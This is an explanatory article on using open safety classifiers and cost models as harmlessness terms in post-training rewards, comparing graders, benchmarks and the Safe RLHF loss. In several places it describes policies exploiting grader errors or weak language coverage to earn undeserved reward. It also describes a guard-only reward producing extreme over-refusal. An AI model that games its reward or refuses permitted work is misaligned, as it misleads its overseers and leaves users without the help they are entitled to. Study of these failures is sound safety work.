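# Open safety classifiers and cost models as harmlessness terms in post-training rewards

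## What a harmlessness term does in post-training

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue whatever text it receives, so a pretrained model given a question may simply add more questions. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant and teach it to refuse requests for harmful help. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

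A harmlessness term is the part of a training reward that penalises harmful answers. Computing it requires judging many thousands of answers, so developers often use an openly released model built for the job, called a *grader*. The grader may be a safety classifier (also called a guard model), such as Llama Guard, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, which labels a prompt or an answer as harmful or not. It may also be a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

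### The training stages

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations and train the policy to reproduce the assistant's side of them, token by token. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loss as the same one used in pretraining, except that the training code masks out the user's words so that the policy learns only to write answers. Developers address safety through the examples they choose. Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that safety examples made up 1.6% of one fine-tuning set and covered harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and harmless requests that look harmful. This kind of fine-tuning gives the policy answers to imitate but no direct signal about which answers to avoid.

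Preference optimisation supplies that signal through comparisons. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Developers usually assemble the pairs before training starts, so the answers may differ from what the policy would write halfway through the run.

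In reinforcement learning the policy writes fresh answers during training. A grader scores each one, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. For ordinary requests the score has often come from a helpfulness reward model, which developers train on people's choices between two answers. The generic objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

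where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes, r is the reward and π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has drifted from that starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, as Lambert explains, while a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. Developers want some such brake because the reward is only a proxy for what they care about, and a policy that moves far enough will tend to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. A harmlessness term changes r and leaves the rest of the objective alone. In its simplest form, r becomes the helpfulness score minus a weight times the harm score.

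Safety training typically consists of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO or reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Reflection followed this order for Beam, but did the safety training on a separate copy of the model. It trained one teacher model for capabilities and another for safety and alignment, then distilled both into the released model.

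### Why a helpfulness reward can favour the harmful answer

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and points to the legal risks, while response B gives a full, well-structured answer. Dai and colleagues expect annotators who judge only helpfulness to choose B, and those who judge only harmlessness to choose A. Annotators also label each response separately as harmful (+1) or harmless (−1), so B gets +1 and A gets −1.

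A helpfulness reward model learns only from people's choices about helpfulness. In the standard model of such choices, the probability that people prefer response B to response A is σ(R(B) − R(A)), where R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If people mostly choose B, training pushes R(B) above R(A), and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards B.

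The objective above has a known exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only possible answers are A, the refusal, and B, the harmful answer. The starting policy refuses 90% of the time, B scores 2 points higher than A on helpfulness, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of B by exp(4), about 55, which raises its probability from 10% to about 86%. The KL penalty limits the size of this shift but not its direction. Subtracting a harm penalty of 3 points from B puts its total 1 point below A's, and the policy then gives the harmful answer only about 1.5% of the time. Real policies choose among far more than two answers, and training stops short of the exact optimum, so only the direction of the effect carries over.

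Dai and colleagues found that a policy's harmlessness improved much less when it was trained on a single overall preference, in which annotators could mark down harmful answers, than when it was trained with a separate cost model. The policy trained on the single preference did become notably more helpful. Agreement between annotators was 61.65% on the single preference, against 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. This is one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, but the problem seems general, because annotators differ in how they weigh helpfulness against harm when they have to combine them in one judgement.

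### Where a safety grader enters

A grader can be used before training to clean the data. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving a model's safety behaviour during further fine-tuning, runs WildGuard over synthetic answers. In the main variant, a model rewrites the answers that WildGuard flags as unsafe, and the new versions are kept. Another variant discards the flagged answers. In both cases the policy learns from the cleaned data, not directly from WildGuard's verdicts.

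Developers also use graders to build preference pairs. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) sample 50 answers to each prompt and score them with the open reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The chosen answer combines a low cost score with a high helpfulness score, which works against curt refusals. The rejected answer is the most harmful candidate, if any are harmful. A prompted language model can also do the scoring. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses a judge model to rate safety from 1 to 5, pairs the highest-rated answer with the lowest, and drops any safety pair whose better answer scores 3 or lower.

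The grader can also score answers during reinforcement learning, where its output serves as the harmlessness term itself. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trains policies for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, so one fairly small run requires scoring 76,800 answers. In its basic setup, the reward on a harmful prompt is one minus the grader's probability that the answer is harmful. This is the most demanding use of a grader, because the policy keeps producing new answers and gets more reward for whatever the grader wrongly passes. When a filter misses harmful answers, the only effect is that those answers get through.

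### Counting refusals and harmful answers

Graders and benchmarks for this kind of training mostly count four outcomes, including refusal, harmful compliance and over-refusal. A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Harmful compliance means giving the harmful help the user asked for. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually one that sounds harmful. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a player who asks how to kill someone in COD Mobile, a video game.

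| | Policy refuses | Policy complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | Correct refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Harmless prompt | Over-refusal | Correct compliance |

Researchers summarise a policy's errors with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. It is often reported for adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's safety training. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the policy refuses.

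Some answers don't fit the table. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) separates full refusals from partial ones, such as a reply that declines to discuss "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to pass the time. Reflection's graders have a category for answers that pivot to something safer, which they treat like refusals. Harm and refusal are also separate properties. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and an absurd refusal are both harmless, so a classifier that detects only harm cannot find the over-refusal, as *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out. An answer to a harmful prompt can avoid refusing and still be too vague to help anyone do damage, so the attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%.

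A model that refuses every prompt has a perfect safety score but is useless. If it receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, its attack success rate is 0 out of 100 on the harmful ones, and its over-refusal rate is 100 out of 100 on the harmless ones. Training can push a model toward this behavior. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how a reward from the guard model alone led to near-perfect safety through an extremely high refusal rate.

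Combining harmful and harmless prompts into one accuracy figure is of limited help because the result depends on the mix. The model that refuses everything scores 50% on the balanced set above. Beam's safety training used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, and the same model would pass 83% of them under a pass-or-fail rule that follows the table. During that stage, Beam's safety teacher refused harmful requests more often (a relative rise of 8.3%) and complied with harmless ones less often (a relative fall of 10.5%), perhaps partly because of the uneven mix. Distillation then partly or mostly reversed both changes, and the released model refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

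Older models show how differently developers can balance refusal against compliance. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% and partially refused another 21.6%. An instruction-tuned Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts in the suite. Either model can look good if only one rate is reported, which is a strong reason to report refusal of safe prompts and compliance with unsafe ones together. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does this in its audit of many models.

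### The main prompt collections

Five collections recur in this literature. They do different jobs, and a good score on one says little about the others.

- WildJailbreak contains 262,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, with harmful and harmless requests in both direct and adversarial wording; *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced it as training data, and researchers also draw test prompts from it.
- WildGuardTest contains 1,725 prompt-and-answer pairs with human labels for harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, and its main use is to test graders.
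- XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming wording and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts.
- OR-Bench also measures over-refusal, with harmless prompts that contain risky-sounding language; its hard subset has 1,319 of them.
- HarmBench is a set of harmful requests with its own open classifier, fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, which decides whether an answer delivers enough of what the request sought to count as a successful attack.

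### Why developers use open graders

Rao and colleagues built WildGuard as an alternative to commercial moderation services, which they describe as costly and "non-static". The obvious commercial option in 2024 was to prompt GPT-4 for every verdict, and the fees add up over a training run. A small classifier running on the developer's own hardware avoids them. Qwen3Guard, for instance, comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

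Cost now looks like a weaker objection, at least to cheap specialised services. Lee and colleagues paid 14 US cents to rescore 4,324 stored answers with Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability. At that rate, scoring all 76,800 answers in one of their training runs would cost about $2.50.

Stability is probably the better reason. Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0 during that study, so the Llama experiments used one version and the Qwen experiments used the other. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of items in every dataset, but the researchers had to rerun their checks to find that out. A team that has downloaded a classifier's weights faces a version change only when it decides to switch.

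Fixed weights also let other people repeat the work. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the cost and reward models from the 2023 Safe RLHF project, so anyone can check their preference pairs by scoring the same answers with the same two models.

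## Choosing an open safety classifier

Most open safety classifiers are language models fine-tuned to decide whether part of a conversation breaks a written set of rules. Developers usually call these rules a policy or a taxonomy. This section calls them a *harm policy* to avoid confusion with the policy being trained. Adding such a classifier to a reward also adds its harm policy, so the choice of classifier partly determines what the trained model will refuse.

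### From language model to classifier

Meta set the pattern with Llama Guard in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: the harm policy, as numbered categories with descriptions; an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's; the conversation; and the output format. The classifier generates either "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a second line with the codes of any violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under the category for criminal planning.

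Each label is a single token in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so a developer can also get a continuous score from the probability of the first token. Write z_unsafe and z_safe for the logits, the raw numbers that the model assigns to the two tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If every other token has negligible probability, the score is

s = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

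The score s is more informative than the label, since scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both produce the label "unsafe". It also lets the developer move the threshold. But s measures the classifier's confidence in its label, not the severity of the harm, so a crude insult can score higher than a subtly worded and much more dangerous set of instructions.

Inan and colleagues needed little data. They took opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, had an internal Llama model write a mix of cooperative and refusing answers, and asked Meta's red team (people who probe models for failures) to label both. This gave 13,997 labelled prompts and answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three quarters of them for 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

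A model trained this way could memorise one harm policy and ignore the rules in the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers randomly removed categories that an example did not violate. In other cases they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

Llama Guard adapts somewhat to new rules. On OpenAI's moderation test set, its area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) was 0.837 with no adaptation, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples per category. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856. Llama Guard had a much larger lead on Meta's test answers, 0.953 to 0.769, but Meta's red team had labelled those answers under Llama Guard's harm policy.

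The current version is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that also accepts images. It came out in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still presents it as the latest. The prompt keeps the 2023 layout, with a category list that developers can edit. The output is still either "safe" or "unsafe", with the violated categories listed if it is "unsafe".

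### Why refusal needs its own label

Llama Guard does not label refusals, so one shortcut is to infer them by counting every answer it labels safe as a refusal and every answer it labels harmful as compliance. Rao and colleagues tried this on 449 answers to XSTest prompts. Human annotators had sorted the answers into 178 refusals and 271 compliances. The paper reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class) with recall (the share of the class that the classifier finds) and is low if either is low.

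| Method | Refusal F1 on XSTest answers |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, inferred from harm labels | 64.1 |
| List of refusal keywords | 71.0 |
| WildGuard | 92.8 |
| GPT-4 | 98.1 |

Labeling all 449 answers as refusals would score 56.8, so the shortcut is barely better than using no classifier. It works better on harmful prompts alone, where Llama Guard 2 reaches 85.0, because an answer that complies with a harmful request is usually harmful. On harmless prompts, it cannot distinguish a helpful answer from an over-refusal, as in the earlier Python example.

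WildGuard predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 86,759 items (48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with answers) covering 13 categories of risk. Most of the items are synthetic. To get matched answers, the researchers sent the same prompts to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply, then used GPT-4 to check the labels. An early version of the classifier often mislabelled answers that comply but carry warnings or caveats, so they had GPT-4 write more answers of that kind.

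Training WildGuard on all three tasks together seems to help it judge answer harm, the task that matters most for a harmlessness term. It averaged 82.4 F1 on this task across four public test sets, against 76.4 for a version trained on this task alone.

The researchers also ran WildGuard as a filter around Tulu 2, an open chat model, on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The filter cut the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 0.4%. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, 53.1% of attacks still succeeded. The comparison favours WildGuard, because Rao and colleagues made its adversarial training prompts with the same method that produced WildJailbreak.

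### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen3Guard also labels refusals, about as accurately as WildGuard. Its main addition is a third harm label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. The Qwen team fine-tuned its Qwen3 models on more than 1.19 million prompts and answers, and most of the labels came from a vote among larger Qwen models.

Few of these examples were clearly controversial, so the team had to create the label. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it worked roughly as follows:

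1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two classifiers on half A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. The different mixes make one classifier stricter than the other.
3. Label half B with both classifiers, and mark an item as controversial wherever they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, then use a larger Qwen model to clean up the labels.

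The report contradicts itself on which mix of examples gives the stricter classifier. In a preliminary experiment, doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive, yet the model with extra safe examples is called "Strict" in the description of the method. The experimental result is more plausible, since a classifier trained on mostly safe text should lean towards "safe". In either case, "controversial" means close to the decision boundary of these particular classifiers, which may not match the questions on which people disagree.

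A developer then chooses between strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode, which counts it as safe. When classifying prompts, the choice of mode can affect scores more than the choice of model. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, whose annotators applied stricter rules, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

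This also inflates the headline averages, because the report picks the better mode separately for each test set. The 8B model's reported average on English prompts is 90.0, but the same figures average about 86 with either mode used throughout, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older open classifier. The effect is small for answers (83.9 as reported, 83.6 in strict mode), which is reassuring because a harmlessness term mostly depends on judging answers.

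### Accuracy on harmful answers

The Qwen team tested its own and older classifiers on seven sets of English answers. NemoGuard is an earlier NVIDIA classifier. The "Think" set contains hand-labelled outputs of reasoning models, including their reasoning traces.

| Classifier | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Think | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 89.8 |
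| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.5 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 59.3 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 71.4 | 86.3 | 94.7 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 57.6 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 86.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 63.3 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 81.1 | 71.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 66.6 | 76.3 | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 70.5 | 78.9 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 92.1 |
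| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 64.2 | 77.3 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 93.7 |

*F1 for detecting harmful answers; higher is better.*

A newer or larger classifier is not always better. Llama Guard 4 scores below Llama Guard 3 on six of the seven sets, and the smallest Qwen3Guard beats WildGuard, which is more than ten times larger, on five.

F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one score, so it does not show which error a classifier makes more often. In training, false alarms would punish good answers. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 was right on 96.1% of harmful prompts but only 57.1% of harmless ones, compared with 89.1% and 91.7% for WildGuard. The figures for harmless prompts may be off because the paper lists all 1,725 WildGuardTest prompts as harmless, although some are harmful.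 The gap between the two classifiers is still large enough to suggest that they make different mistakes.

### Why the scores differ so much

Almost every classifier scores lowest on the SafeRLHF column. Weak classifiers are probably not the main reason, since GPT-4 scored only 67.9 on that set when Rao and colleagues tested it. The best score on it in their comparison was 72.1, from BeaverDam, a classifier from the BeaverTails project, which shares several researchers with Safe RLHF. BeaverDam scored just 58.4 on HarmBench. It seems to have learned one group's idea of harm, which helps on that group's data and hurts elsewhere. A developer combining Llama Guard 3 with the Safe RLHF cost model could therefore expect the two to disagree on many answers.

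Harm policies can conflict even where the category names match. Under Llama Guard's original rules, if a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any reply that does not provide links to health resources is a violation. Qwen3Guard's rules cover content that encourages self-harm or describes methods, so a supportive reply without such links would violate only Llama Guard's rules. Inan and colleagues note that two taxonomies can align perfectly and still differ on what counts as a violation.

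The Qwen team found that these conflicts are worse for prompts than for answers. It suggests this is because some datasets label borderline prompts as safe, on the assumption that the model will answer them well, while others label them as unsafe. This is another reason to compare graders on answers when the reward will score answers.

People also disagree when they apply the same rules. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuardTest, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

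κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.50 for answer harm, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.72 for refusal. If half the answers in a set were harmful, a kappa of 0.50 would mean two annotators gave the same label 75% of the time.

Majority voting removes some of this noise, and the researchers rechecked by hand every item where GPT-4 disagreed with the vote. Even so, no classifier in the Qwen report reaches 80 on answer harm in WildGuardTest, and GPT-4 scored 77.3. Refusal scores on the same set are around 90. Part of the shortfall on harm probably comes from disagreement among people, which better classifiers can't remove. A reward based on refusal labels should therefore be less noisy than one based on harm labels.

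### Classifiers that take the rules at run time

If no existing classifier matches the intended harm policy, a developer can train a new one or use one that accepts a written policy with each request. Accepting a written policy is the main feature of several classifiers released since late 2025.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open-weight models that reason through a supplied harm policy before labelling content. In one internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all of them. The 120b model scored 46.3% and the 20b model 43.6%, about level with the much larger GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%. OpenAI says a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*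 recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for developers with few labelled examples and for uses where speed is less important.

Pasting new rules into an ordinary classifier's prompt is no substitute for using a classifier designed for user-written rules. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3Guard 8B the rules from DynaBench, a test of compliance with user-written rules, as context. It caught six of 267 violations, for an F1 of 4.4, because it kept applying its built-in categories. DynaGuard 8B, which is designed for user-written rules, had an F1 of 77.3.

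AdaGuard 8B scored 76.1 on the same test, although it started from Qwen3Guard's weights. Its training data includes cases where the recorded behaviour stays the same but the rules, and therefore the correct label, change. This extends the idea behind Llama Guard's removed categories. AdaGuard is designed to check the actions of AI agents, so it is not an obvious choice for grading chat answers. It beats DynaGuard by more than 21 points on its own test set, while DynaGuard is slightly ahead on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers built. Both results deserve some discount because each model leads on its own developers' benchmark.

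Having a classifier reason before it gives a label does not reliably improve its score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter classifier that accepts custom rules and can reason or answer directly. Reasoning raised its score from 0.72 to 0.83 under rules for game development but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under rules for film production. On a general safety test, reasoning lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.86. A developer would have to test both modes with the rules they plan to use.

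IBM's Granite Guardian takes a criterion written in plain language and returns yes or no, and its token probabilities can be used as a score. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* lists a recent version with 8 billion parameters. Its built-in criteria include "evasiveness", which means failing to engage without giving a sufficient reason. This criterion is closer to over-refusal than a plain refusal label is, because a plain label doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

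Two other designs keep a fixed list of categories but make it adjustable. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) adds an optional written policy that can change the criteria for existing categories. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets users switch categories on or off for each request and set any threshold between 0 and 1, whereas Qwen3Guard has only two modes.

### What matters in a training run

| Classifier | Refusal output | Languages | Custom rules at run time |
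|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | No | Mainly English | Yes, through the category list |
| WildGuard | Yes | Weaker outside English | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Yes | 119 languages and dialects | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Only if the rules ask for it | No classification results by language | Yes |
| Granite Guardian | "Evasiveness" criterion | English | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 | No | 12 | Yes |

If the reward is meant to discourage over-refusal, it is almost essential that the classifier also labels refusals. On WildGuardTest, Qwen3Guard finds 97% to 99% of refusals, but about one in six answers that it labels as refusals are not refusals according to the annotators. A reward that penalises refusals would wrongly penalise those answers. Many disputed cases depend on how refusal is defined. Rao and colleagues count an answer that redirects the user, or declines only part of a request, as a refusal,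 but not one that refuses and then complies anyway.

Language coverage matters because a policy trained in several languages can earn undeserved reward in those where the classifier is weak. On a multilingual test in the Qwen report, WildGuard's F1 for detecting harmful answers falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while that of Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode falls from 78.4 to 77.2.

Reasoning models also produce traces to grade. These are long and informal, and the model often considers harmful options before rejecting them. The Qwen team included traces from several reasoning models in its classifier's training data, which probably explains much of the classifier's lead on the Think set. A long trace plus the conversation could also exceed Llama Guard 4's maximum context, which *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, lists as 8,192 tokens. It lists 32,768 for WildGuard.

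Speed depends on output length as well as model size. RePolicy limited Llama Guard 4 to 16 output tokens, enough for a label and categories, while Feng and colleagues allowed DynaGuard 1,024. Over tens of thousands of answers, that difference could determine whether the grader or the policy slows training. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that most current open classifiers have 1 to 9 billion parameters and need a GPU to run at a usable speed. Given these figures, Qwen3Guard 0.6B looks like a sensible first choice for a large run, perhaps with a bigger classifier rechecking a sample of its labels.

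Licences vary among open safety classifiers. Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard all use Apache 2.0, though OpenAI adds a usage policy to gpt-oss-safeguard. Nemotron 3.5 is also subject to Google's terms for Gemma, the model it is built on. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, developers must request access to Llama Guard's weights, which fall under Meta's community licence. A developer should check whether the terms allow training another model on the classifier's output, which is a different use from filtering.

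A classifier's fit with the intended harm policy probably matters most. Huang and colleagues argue that a cautious guard attached to a model with more permissive guidelines will block answers that the guidelines allow. In a reward, the same mismatch would teach the model to stop giving those answers. For example, Meta's category list for Llama Guard includes "Specialized Advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice. A developer building a health assistant would need to remove or rewrite that category before training, or the reward would penalise the assistant for giving medical advice. Benchmark scores do not reveal this mismatch. A more direct check is to have people label a few hundred of the model's own answers under the intended rules, then compare their labels with each candidate classifier's.

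## Training or reusing a cost model

A cost model learns from safe and unsafe labels and from people's judgments about which of two harmful answers is worse. These judgments carry information about the severity of a harm, which a safety classifier's score does not measure. The best-known cost models come from the Safe RLHF project at Peking University.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

Annotators for Safe RLHF first labelled each prompt-answer pair as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. A risk in any category made the pair unsafe, while a refusal of a dangerous request counted as safe. The annotators then ranked two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, even when both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

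The categories include violence, child abuse, privacy violation and financial crime, but also "Controversial Topics, Politics" and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying. This breadth may partly explain why most classifiers score poorly on the project's data. Unlike with Llama Guard, a developer who reuses the cost model can't edit its harm policy in a prompt.

Annotators agreed more often on separate judgements (69.00% for helpfulness, 66.53% for safety) than on one overall preference (61.65%). Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the margin over chance was about 40% larger for safety than for the overall preference. Dai and colleagues also checked a tenth of the annotators' work themselves, and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall preferences.

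A larger follow-up supports the separation. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, trained three Alpaca models, which are Llama models fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the model it started from.

| Starting model | Harmlessness, merged | Harmlessness, separate | Helpfulness, merged | Helpfulness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
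| Alpaca 1 | 86.1% | 86.5% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca 2 | 88.6% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca 3 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Separate judgements did better in every case, though barely for Alpaca 1's harmlessness. Only the policies with separate judgements were trained with a safety constraint, so the change in annotation may not account for the whole gain.

The helpfulness and harmlessness rankings are not fully independent either. In one example from the dataset, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests consulting an attorney. The second answer is ranked higher on both harmlessness and helpfulness. The helpfulness guidelines also favour a refusal with an explanation over a bare one. A helpfulness reward model trained on these rankings should therefore favour harmful answers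 less strongly than the serial-killer example suggested.

### The loss function

Dai and colleagues built their cost model from LLaMA-7B, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, C. For each pair of answers, write y_w for the more harmful one and y_l for the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, as before. For one pair, the loss is

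L = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

The first term is the same pairwise loss that trains a helpfulness reward model, except that the "winner" is the more harmful answer. It shrinks as the gap between the two costs grows. It does not set the zero point, because adding 5 to every cost leaves every gap unchanged.

The other two terms fix the zero point. Dai and colleagues derive them by imagining an answer y_0 that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. An unsafe answer y should rank as more harmful than y_0, and the pairwise model gives this a probability of σ(C(y) − 0), or σ(C(y)). A safe answer should rank as less harmful than y_0, which has a probability of σ(0 − C(y)), or σ(−C(y)). Both cases can be written as σ(s · C(y)), where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Nobody has to write y_0, because the safety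 label is enough to determine how y should rank against it.

Suppose the cost model scores a harmful answer at 1.2 and a harmless one at −0.4. Now add 0.8 to both scores, which gives 2.0 and 0.4:

| Part of the loss | Costs 1.2 and −0.4 | Costs 2.0 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking term | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Sign term, harmful answer | 0.263 | 0.127 |
| Sign term, harmless answer | 0.513 | 0.913 |
| Total | 0.960 | 1.224 |

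The gap is 1.6 in both cases, so the ranking term does not change. The shift slightly improves the harmful answer's sign term but puts the harmless answer on the wrong side of zero, and the total loss rises from about 0.96 to about 1.22. Training would push the harmless answer's cost back down. From the second round of training on, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of each cost, which discourages very large scores.

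*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons in this loss outweigh the safety labels, because a prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. It also objects that the ranking term must give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. In the paper's example, a Safe RLHF cost model scored two safe answers as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. The paper's own cost model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat model, scored them as safe, at 0.05 and 0.35.

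The counting argument is weaker than it looks. The loss above includes two sign terms for every comparison, so six answers give 15 ranking terms and 30 sign terms, with each answer's label counted five times. Two harmless answers can also have different costs that are both below zero, such as −1 and −3. The loss function therefore does not make false alarms inevitable, though they may still be a problem.

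The 2023 paper is the better source for reimplementing the loss, because Ji and colleagues' 2024 formula leaves out the ranking term. The omission is probably a misprint, since their text still describes a pairwise ranking loss.

### Accuracy and the zero boundary

Dai and colleagues repeated the whole process three times. In each round they collected judgements on answers from the latest policy and trained a new cost model. They then trained a unified cost model on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds.

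| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two answers by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The unified model ranks about three pairs in ten differently from the annotators. Since annotators disagreed with one another on about a third of safety judgements, a better model might not score much higher. The model also puts about one answer in seven on the wrong side of zero. Its safe-or-unsafe accuracy fell sharply after round 1, when the researchers began adding prompts designed to break the latest policy. The remaining harmful answers were probably subtler by then, although the test sets also differed.

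Errors around zero matter because constrained training compares the policy's average cost with a fixed threshold. Ji and colleagues checked the boundary by asking people to grade the safety of answers, with grades of 3 or below meaning unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, so the boundary is about right on average, but individual answers can still fall on the wrong side.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how much the average level of a score can matter. Han trained a small vision-language model with limits on harmful answers and refusals, using probabilities from an open 4-billion-parameter model as the costs. This grader ranked harmful answers above harmless ones fairly well, but the average refusal probability it assigned on harmless prompts was 0.18, when the true refusal rate was 0.02. Training therefore kept pushing the policy to refuse less, although the policy hardly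 refused.

Han corrected the scores with a mapping that preserves their order, fitted on 200 labelled answers for each question put to the grader. Harmful answers on held-out adversarial prompts fell from 8.9% with no limits to 7.6% with uncorrected scores and 4.8% with corrected scores, averaged over three runs. Refusals of 100 held-out harmless prompts rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. A cost model's scores could have the same problem, and a test that measures only ranking would miss it.

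### Is a plain classifier good enough?
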